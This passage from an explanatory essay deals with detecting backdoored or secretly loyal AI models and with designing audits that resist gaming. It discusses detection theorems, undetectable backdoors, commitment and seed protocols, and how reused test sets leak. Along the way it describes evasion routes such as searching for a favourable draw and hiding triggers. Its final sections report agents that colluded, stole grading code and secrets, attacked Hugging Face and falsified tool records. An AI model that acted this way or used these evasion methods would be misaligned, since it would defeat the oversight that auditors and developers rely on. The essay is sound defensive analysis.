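3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* at the trigger, but may differ from *f* on at most a fraction *ε* of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* and a random input, or *f*\* and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

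The defender sees the whole function, and the attacker knows the defender's method. Guessing is right half the time.

Whether the defender can do better depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, functions that return yes for numbers above some threshold and no for the rest can give either answer for a single number. But for any two numbers, such as 3 and 5, none of these functions returns yes for the smaller and no for the larger, so the VC dimension is 1.

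Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power has a lowest achievable chance of error roughly proportional to *ε* times the VC dimension, capped at 50 per cent, the error rate of a pure guess. Such a defender can therefore spot the trigger reliably if *ε* is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

In the proof, the defender relearns the function from its outputs on a random sample of ordinary inputs, then predicts the output at the suspicious input. A sample of about 1/(5*ε*) inputs has at most a 20 per cent chance of including one that the attacker changed, so in most samples every output matches the original function's. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and takes the majority prediction. If that differs from the suspect function's actual output, the input is probably the trigger.

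Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the attacker may change one input in 100,000. Each sample then has about 20,000 inputs, and a prediction from an unspoiled sample is wrong at most 0.05 per cent of the time on average. With enough repetitions, the defender's overall chance of error is at most about 0.15 per cent.

The trigger must be chosen at random, because a learner's average error measures how well it predicts random inputs, not inputs an attacker picked for being hard to predict. The attacker must also choose *f* before seeing the trigger. Suppose every function in the class returns yes on exactly one input. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose the function that returns yes only there, then backdoor it by moving the yes to another input. With or without a backdoor, the defender would almost always see a function with a single yes and an input that gets a no.

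The auditor's own randomness also helps here. If the auditor used the same published sample every time, the attacker could concentrate the permitted changes on it.

None of this carries over easily to the minister's model. The technical lead chose the activation condition deliberately, and Christiano and colleagues point out that the same gap exists for an AI system that learns on its own to behave well only in training. The defender in the game also receives the suspicious input, so the result applies to a monitor that checks each request during use. An auditor who examines the model before release has to find the suspicious input first.

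The guarantee is weak for large models too. If a model with 70 billion weights has a VC dimension of at least 70 billion, which is plausible, the proof guarantees an error below 1 per cent only if the attacker changes fewer than about one input in 100 trillion.

Computing power also limits the defender. The exact procedure is impractically slow, although a fast version exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. For the class of all reasonably small circuits, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, under standard assumptions about cryptography and program obfuscation.

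The defender may be able to avoid relearning. Decision trees reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree is reasonably small, the defender can spot the trigger by counting the questions on its path through the tree. Isolating a rare exception takes a long series of questions, which ordinary inputs seldom go through. This test needs no random sample. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar tests based on how other systems compute their answers, but so far they have few examples.

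### Backdoors that escape every efficient test

Christiano and colleagues gave the defender a suspicious input because an earlier paper had proved that detection can be impossible for any realistic tester without one. In that paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the attacker can use a secret key to change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer.

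Their first theorem covers testers who can only query the model. An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester without the key can find a single input on which the backdoored and original versions differ, even if the tester can query both. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The theorem assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

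The second theorem covers testers who can see all the weights and the training data. For two ways of training simple networks, no efficient tester of this kind can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The result assumes, for one training method, that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve and, for the other, that it is hard to find a planted group of fully connected points in a large random graph.

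An auditor's secret draw can't help against these backdoors because the theorems already cover testers that use as many random numbers as they like, chosen after the model is final. Suppose a random audit exposed the backdoor 1 per cent of the time. Drawing and running an audit would then be an efficient test that works 1 per cent of the time, far more often than the theorems permit. Running it 1,000 times would not help either, because that is also an efficient test. In terms of the hedging game, the implanter, who holds the useful key here, can cover every audit that anyone could feasibly run with one preparation, so *v* is practically zero.

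More computing power would not always be enough for an auditor to detect a backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove this in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* for some deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. If that layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, even a test with unlimited time has an advantage of at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors, in telling a backdoored model from a clean one. The backdoor lets its owner find pairs of different inputs to which the model responds almost identically, which is very different from making the model loyal to a minister.

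Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the earlier theorem about testers who see everything applies only to networks with one hidden layer. They add that in one of the theorem's two cases, someone without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than the backdoor's owner can.

The assumptions behind these theorems have recently faced unusually powerful attacks. In a joint statement of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, though not in the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by cryptographers, Anthropic also found a theoretical quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, while its other results strengthened the case for lattices without that structure. The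 theorem about questioning the model would still hold if any particular cipher were broken, because it needs only some one-way function to exist.

Fresh randomness can still help earlier, during training. The theorem about fully visible models assumes that the attacker controls the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly. The developer could then, they suggest, prove that it had followed the agreed training procedure. Such proofs take much more computing than the training itself. They also require a standard procedure, and companies change theirs with every new model.

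### A loyalty that has to act often

These theorems help an implanter much less if the model has to act in ordinary conversations. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that inputs which trigger an undetectable backdoor must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, since otherwise a random sample would reveal them. If the minister's model slanted one answer in 1,000, a random sample of about 3,000 realistic conversations would probably expose the slant under any cryptographic assumption, unless the model recognised the test or the reviewer missed the slant.

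The implanter could restrict the loyalty to inputs that carry a secret trigger, and the theorems might then apply. But like a loyalty that needs a password, this loyalty would help the minister only where an accomplice could get the trigger into the conversation. That makes the threat much narrower, though an accomplice who prepares documents for a ministry could still influence some important decisions.

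How the implanter puts the trigger into the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who relies entirely on training examples labelled to show which inputs should set off the behaviour. The model has to learn the rule from these examples. Anyone else with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule equally well, so a rule that is too hard for others to learn is also too hard for the attacker's model.

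Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule was simple: the behaviour depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85 to 93 per cent. The other rule combined all 16 numbers in a way related to a hard cryptographic problem. On this rule, the attacker's and defender's models both scored about 50 per cent on new examples, no better than chance, although the attacker's models had memorised much of their training data.

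The activation condition of the minister's model is learnable, because the technical lead taught it through examples, but the auditor has difficulty getting examples to learn from. Kaneko also tried an existing method that guesses triggers from the model alone. It worked as well as correct labels when the trigger consisted of one or two phrases. With three to eight phrases, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000. A condition such as "a civil servant with a real decision to make" has no fixed phrases. Kaneko's result also does not cover an insider who changes the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training, and a technical lead may be able to do both.

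## Drawing, guarding and reusing the secret

A technical lead who can't prepare for every likely draw may still find out the actual one, or pass the audit with one model and release another. A fixed order of events prevents the simplest forms of both. It doesn't stop people or models from stealing the draw, and an auditor who reuses a draw reveals some of it each time.

### Five steps in a fixed order

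1. The developer commits to the weights by publishing a hash of the file, a short value that would change if anyone altered a single weight.
2. The auditor makes the draw.
3. The auditor runs the tests on the committed weights.
4. The auditor publishes the result.
5. The auditor reveals the draw, so that others can repeat the audit, or retires it and never uses it again.

A draw made before the commitment can leak while the implanter is still training. A commitment to several models creates a similar problem, because the lead can choose among them after seeing the draw. Suppose the lead publishes hashes of 100 slightly different models and announces only after the draw which one the company will release. If each model has an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one escapes is 99.4 per cent. The developer therefore has to commit to a single model for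 each draw.

The auditor's own choices also have to be final before the draw, so that the results can't influence them. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) has the parties settle the prompt generator, the scoring rules and the method of turning a random value into prompts before that value exists.

If the auditor reveals the draw before running the tests, a developer that hosts the model can falsify its answers to exactly those prompts, even though the weights can no longer change. If the auditor shows the developer the draw before publishing the result, the two may argue over individual prompts until they have removed the awkward ones.

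Auditors who work inside a company are exposed to this kind of pressure. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, and thezvi quotes some of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask one of the assessors, Apollo Research, to remove confidential information from its reports. This can include the evidence behind a conclusion, though OpenAI may not request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. An auditor under such terms could publish a hash of the full results before handing them over. A court or regulator with access to the originals could then check that nobody had changed them.

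### Tying the result to the model in use

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show which file a server is running. In the minister's case, the lead could let the auditor test the committed weights and then give civil servants a different model. An auditor who has the weights can calculate the hash before testing. Somebody also has to check the production servers repeatedly after release.

Zero-knowledge proofs are another way to make this link. They show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private data it used. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses them for both training and auditing. The developer first publishes commitments to its training data. Public random bits then set the order in which the model sees the data, so the developer can't choose an order that suits it. The developer proves that each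 training step followed the agreed procedure, and commits to the final weights. When an auditor asks for a test, the developer runs it and proves that the test used those weights.

This would also help an auditor who wants to search the training data. The lead could no longer remove the incriminating conversations before handing the data over, because training on the remaining data would not produce the same weights. But Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't protect against poisoned data. If the lead commits to a dataset that contains the loyal conversations, correct training on it produces a loyal model. The auditor would still have to ask the right question about the data, such as how many conversations mention the minister.

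The proofs take much longer to produce than to check. For MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million weights, producing a proof for a single training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds. A language model with 70 billion weights is roughly 20,000 times larger than MobileNet v2.

The same weights can also behave differently in different products. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in one security test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. The commitment should therefore cover the weights, system prompt, tools and settings. If the developer changes any of them after the audit, the result no longer applies.

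### Private draws and public seeds

An auditor who generates a random seed in private can hide it from the developer, but outsiders can't tell whether the auditor tried several seeds and kept a convenient one. A public seed removes this doubt if the parties agree to take it from a particular lottery held after the commitment, since anyone can then generate the same prompts. Couteau and colleagues suggest a lottery because anyone able to rig it would normally have a more profitable use for that ability.

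Using the hash of the weights as the seed would let the implanter search for a favourable draw. If 99 draws in 100 would expose the model, the implanter could change one unimportant weight, calculate the new hash and repeat until the draw would not expose it, which would take about 100 attempts on average.

With a public seed, the developer learns the prompts as soon as everyone else does. That does no harm if the auditor runs the model on separate hardware. If the developer runs it, the auditor can combine a public seed with a secret one. The auditor picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to it before the lottery, then uses a hash of the secret number and the lottery result as the seed. The auditor can't steer the draw, because the lottery comes after the commitment, and the developer can't calculate the draw without the secret number. If that number leaks before the lottery, the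 implanter still doesn't know the draw. After the audit, the auditor reveals the number so that everyone can check the prompts.

Couteau and colleagues instead make the prompts public and keep the auditor's checks secret, so that the developer can do most of the work without the auditor having to trust it. Suppose the developer claims that reviewers would object to 1 per cent of the model's answers, and the auditor wants to reject this claim if it is wrong by more than 10 percentage points. Under their formula, a public seed has to select 2,952 prompts for the sample to be representative with 95 per cent confidence. In the simplest version, the developer publishes a score for every answer. If the claim is that far off and the sample is representative, either the scores visibly contradict the claim or at least 2.5 per cent of them are false. An auditor who rescores 119 randomly chosen answers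 then has a 95 per cent chance of finding a false score.

The developer must not know which 119 answers the auditor will check until it has published all the scores. Otherwise it could falsify the scores of any of the other 2,833. A public seed can select the test, but the auditor needs a fresh secret to choose which answers to check.

A second version of the protocol needs shorter messages. The developer reports only the total number of bad answers, and the auditor secretly picks one answer to check. The developer divides the total between the two halves of the list. The auditor names the half that contains the chosen answer, and they repeat the process on that half until only the chosen answer is left. A developer that reported a false total has to decide which half will contain the error before it knows which half the auditor will name.

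One public sample can serve any number of auditors and several scoring rules. Ten rules fixed in advance require 4,794 prompts, compared with 2,952 for one. But detecting an error as small as one answer in 1,000 would require the developer to score nearly 30 million answers and the auditor about 12,000.

Disagreement between reviewers also limits the guarantee. If the developer's and the auditor's reviewers judge 4 per cent of answers differently, the guarantee doesn't cover errors of 8 percentage points or less. Like private reference answers, this method therefore suits plain violations better than slanted advice.

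### How a secret wears out

A developer that resubmits a revised model after each verdict learns a little about any prompts the auditor reuses. The auditor can calculate how many extra prompts make up for this.

Let *n* be the number of prompts, *e* the largest acceptable error in the measured rate of misbehaviour, and *d* the acceptable probability of a larger error. For a model that the developer chose without any knowledge of the prompts, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, gives

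Pr[error larger than *e*] ≤ 2e^(−2*ne*²), where the e raised to a power is the constant 2.718….

Now suppose the developer receives *k* verdicts, each either pass or fail, and revises the model after each one. The lead might plan to submit one version after a pass and another after a fail, and so on. There are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of *k* verdicts, so at most 2ᵏ different models can come out of this plan. The plan existed before the draw, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of those models separately. The probability that the sample is misleading about at least one of them is no more than 2ᵏ times the bound for a single model. Setting this equal to *d* gives

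*n* = ln(2 × 2ᵏ / *d*) / (2*e*²).

With *e* and *d* both at 0.05, the auditor needs about 740 prompts for one audit. Each verdict adds about 139 to that number, so the auditor needs about 3,500 after 20 verdicts. If the auditor keeps using the original 740, the guaranteed margin of error grows from 5 percentage points to about 11 after those 20 verdicts.

A loyalty may appear far too rarely for an accuracy of 5 points to be useful. The last column of the table therefore covers a stricter audit, which passes a model only if none of its answers reveals misbehaviour. The column gives the number of prompts needed for a 95 per cent chance that every model with a misbehaviour rate of at least one in 1,000 will fail.

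| What the developer has learned | Possible models | Prompts to measure a rate within 5 points | Prompts to catch a rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 740 | 3,000 |
| Up to 20 fails, stopping at the first pass | 21 | 1,350 | 6,040 |
| Any 20 pass-or-fail verdicts | 2²⁰ | 3,510 | 16,900 |
| 20 scores, each to the nearest per cent | 101²⁰ | 19,200 | 95,300 |

Coarse verdicts make a secret last longer. They work best if the developer must stop at the first pass, because the 21st version then exists only if the first 20 all failed. That leaves 21 possible models instead of about a million. If the auditor instead returns the prompts that the model failed, the lead can train on them.

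The disadvantage is that an honest developer can't do much with the word "fail". The auditor can help by releasing the details of a failed audit, retiring that draw, and testing the next version on new prompts.

When a generator can easily supply new prompts, drawing a fresh set for each audit is better than reusing one. For 21 audits with an accuracy of 5 points and an overall risk of 5 per cent, fresh sets of about 1,350 prompts require about 28,000 runs of the model in total. Reusing one set requires about 74,000, because the set needs 3,510 prompts to allow for any pattern of verdicts. Reuse is worthwhile mainly when each test case is expensive, for example because a specialist has to write the reference answer.

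Even with fresh draws, an implanter can pass by luck after enough attempts. If each audit has a 95 per cent chance of catching the model, an implanter with 20 attempts has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once. The auditor therefore has to limit or count the attempts. A finding that suggests a secret loyalty should lead to an investigation of who trained the model, not another submission.

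### The reusable holdout

In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a less wasteful way to reuse private data. A holdout is data set aside for a final check. Statisticians who check many ideas against the same holdout eventually find one that fits it by chance.

In an audit, their method would use two sets of prompts from the same generator, a practice set that the developer can see and a private one. The auditor runs each new version on both. If the two results differ by less than a threshold with a little random noise added, the auditor reports only the practice result. The developer could have calculated that itself, so it learns almost nothing about the private set. If the results differ by more, the auditor reports the private result with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the auditor retires the private set.

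Suppose the minister's model slants none of its answers on the practice set but 6 per cent on the private set. The auditor would report a figure near 6 per cent, which is above the 3 per cent threshold. The gap between the two sets would also suggest that someone had trained the model on the practice prompts.

The budget shrinks only when the results disagree, so a private set can remain usable for a very large number of submissions from a developer who doesn't overfit to the practice prompts. Dwork and colleagues tested the method on random data, where no classifier can be right more than half the time. Repeated use of an ordinary holdout made a worthless classifier look better than chance, but their version did not. The noise is a serious drawback for detecting rare loyalties, because a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 answers would fall below a threshold of several per cent and go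 undetected.

### People and logs

The bound assumes that the developer learns only the verdicts. A member of the auditor's staff could reveal the entire draw in one message, so the auditor should make the draw as late as possible and show it to few people. Private information retrieval doesn't prevent leaks through the developer's logs, because a live model has to receive the prompt itself. After an audit on the developer's servers, it is safest to treat the prompts as public.

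Auditors on the developer's premises have even less privacy. In a pilot review in July and August 2026, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This arrangement, designed to protect OpenAI's secrets, does not keep the evaluators' secrets from OpenAI. An auditor working this way should make the draw elsewhere and bring in the prompts only just before the tests start.

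### When the model steals the test

The model under test can also steal the secret. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. An agent proves success by retrieving a flag, a piece of data from inside the target system. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

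Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. The flags came from a keyed hash that used the default seed instead of a randomly drawn secret, and one agent confirmed this by matching the result to a real flag. A fresh, private seed would have made the flags impossible to calculate, although the agents might still have tried to steal it.

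The agents hesitated to use the flags because they believed the scoring program would also read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. Their uncertainty about the scoring therefore protected the test for a while, but gave them a reason to break into another company.

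Some agents were willing to fail their own tasks to gather information for the others. They set up automatic signals that would report back on the scoring program after they had submitted their answers. An auditor who applies the reuse bound should therefore count the verdicts on all copies of a model that can communicate with each other together, rather than counting each copy's verdicts separately.

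The agents obtained private test material. OpenAI reports that on July 12 one of them used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file belonging to CyberGym, another security benchmark. On July 19, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. An agent also took control of the connection points other agents were using for a challenge. OpenAI, as quoted in thezvi's *AI #195* (2026), said that agents also retrieved private grading code that day.

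Committing to the weights before the draw doesn't stop a model from looking up answers during the test, because that requires no change to its weights. The auditor has to keep the draw and the scoring on machines that the model can't reach, even indirectly. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through a server that supplied their software packages. The auditor also needs an independent record of what happened. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the recorded output of their tools.

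Models can also publish a draw. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to have read-only internet access, but they used the wiki to share answers to a timed research task. Later models may learn from such pages during training, so an auditor should not reuse prompts that an agent with internet access has seen.

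### Splitting the secret

Several parties can jointly create a seed that none of them controls. Suppose three auditors choose the numbers 37, 82 and 55, add them and keep the last two digits. The total is 174, so the seed is 74. If at least one of them chooses at random and keeps the number secret, the others can't predict the seed.

All three auditors have to commit to their numbers before anyone reveals one. Otherwise the third auditor could see 37 and 82, decide that 03 would be a convenient seed, and choose 84. Even with commitments, the last auditor to reveal a number can calculate the seed first and refuse to continue. The rules should therefore cover this case in advance, for instance by replacing the missing number with a new lottery result. The proofs of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues can use a similar joint procedure, which involved more than 75 parties, only one of which has to be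 honest.

This protects the seed only until someone turns it into prompts. To limit the damage from a later leak, five auditors could each draw and run a fifth of the tests without seeing the others' prompts. If one auditor's 600 prompts leak, out of 3,000 in total, the remaining 2,400 still have a 91 per cent chance of exposing a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 answers, compared with 95 per cent for the full set. But if all five run their tests on the developer's servers, an insider there can read all 3,000.
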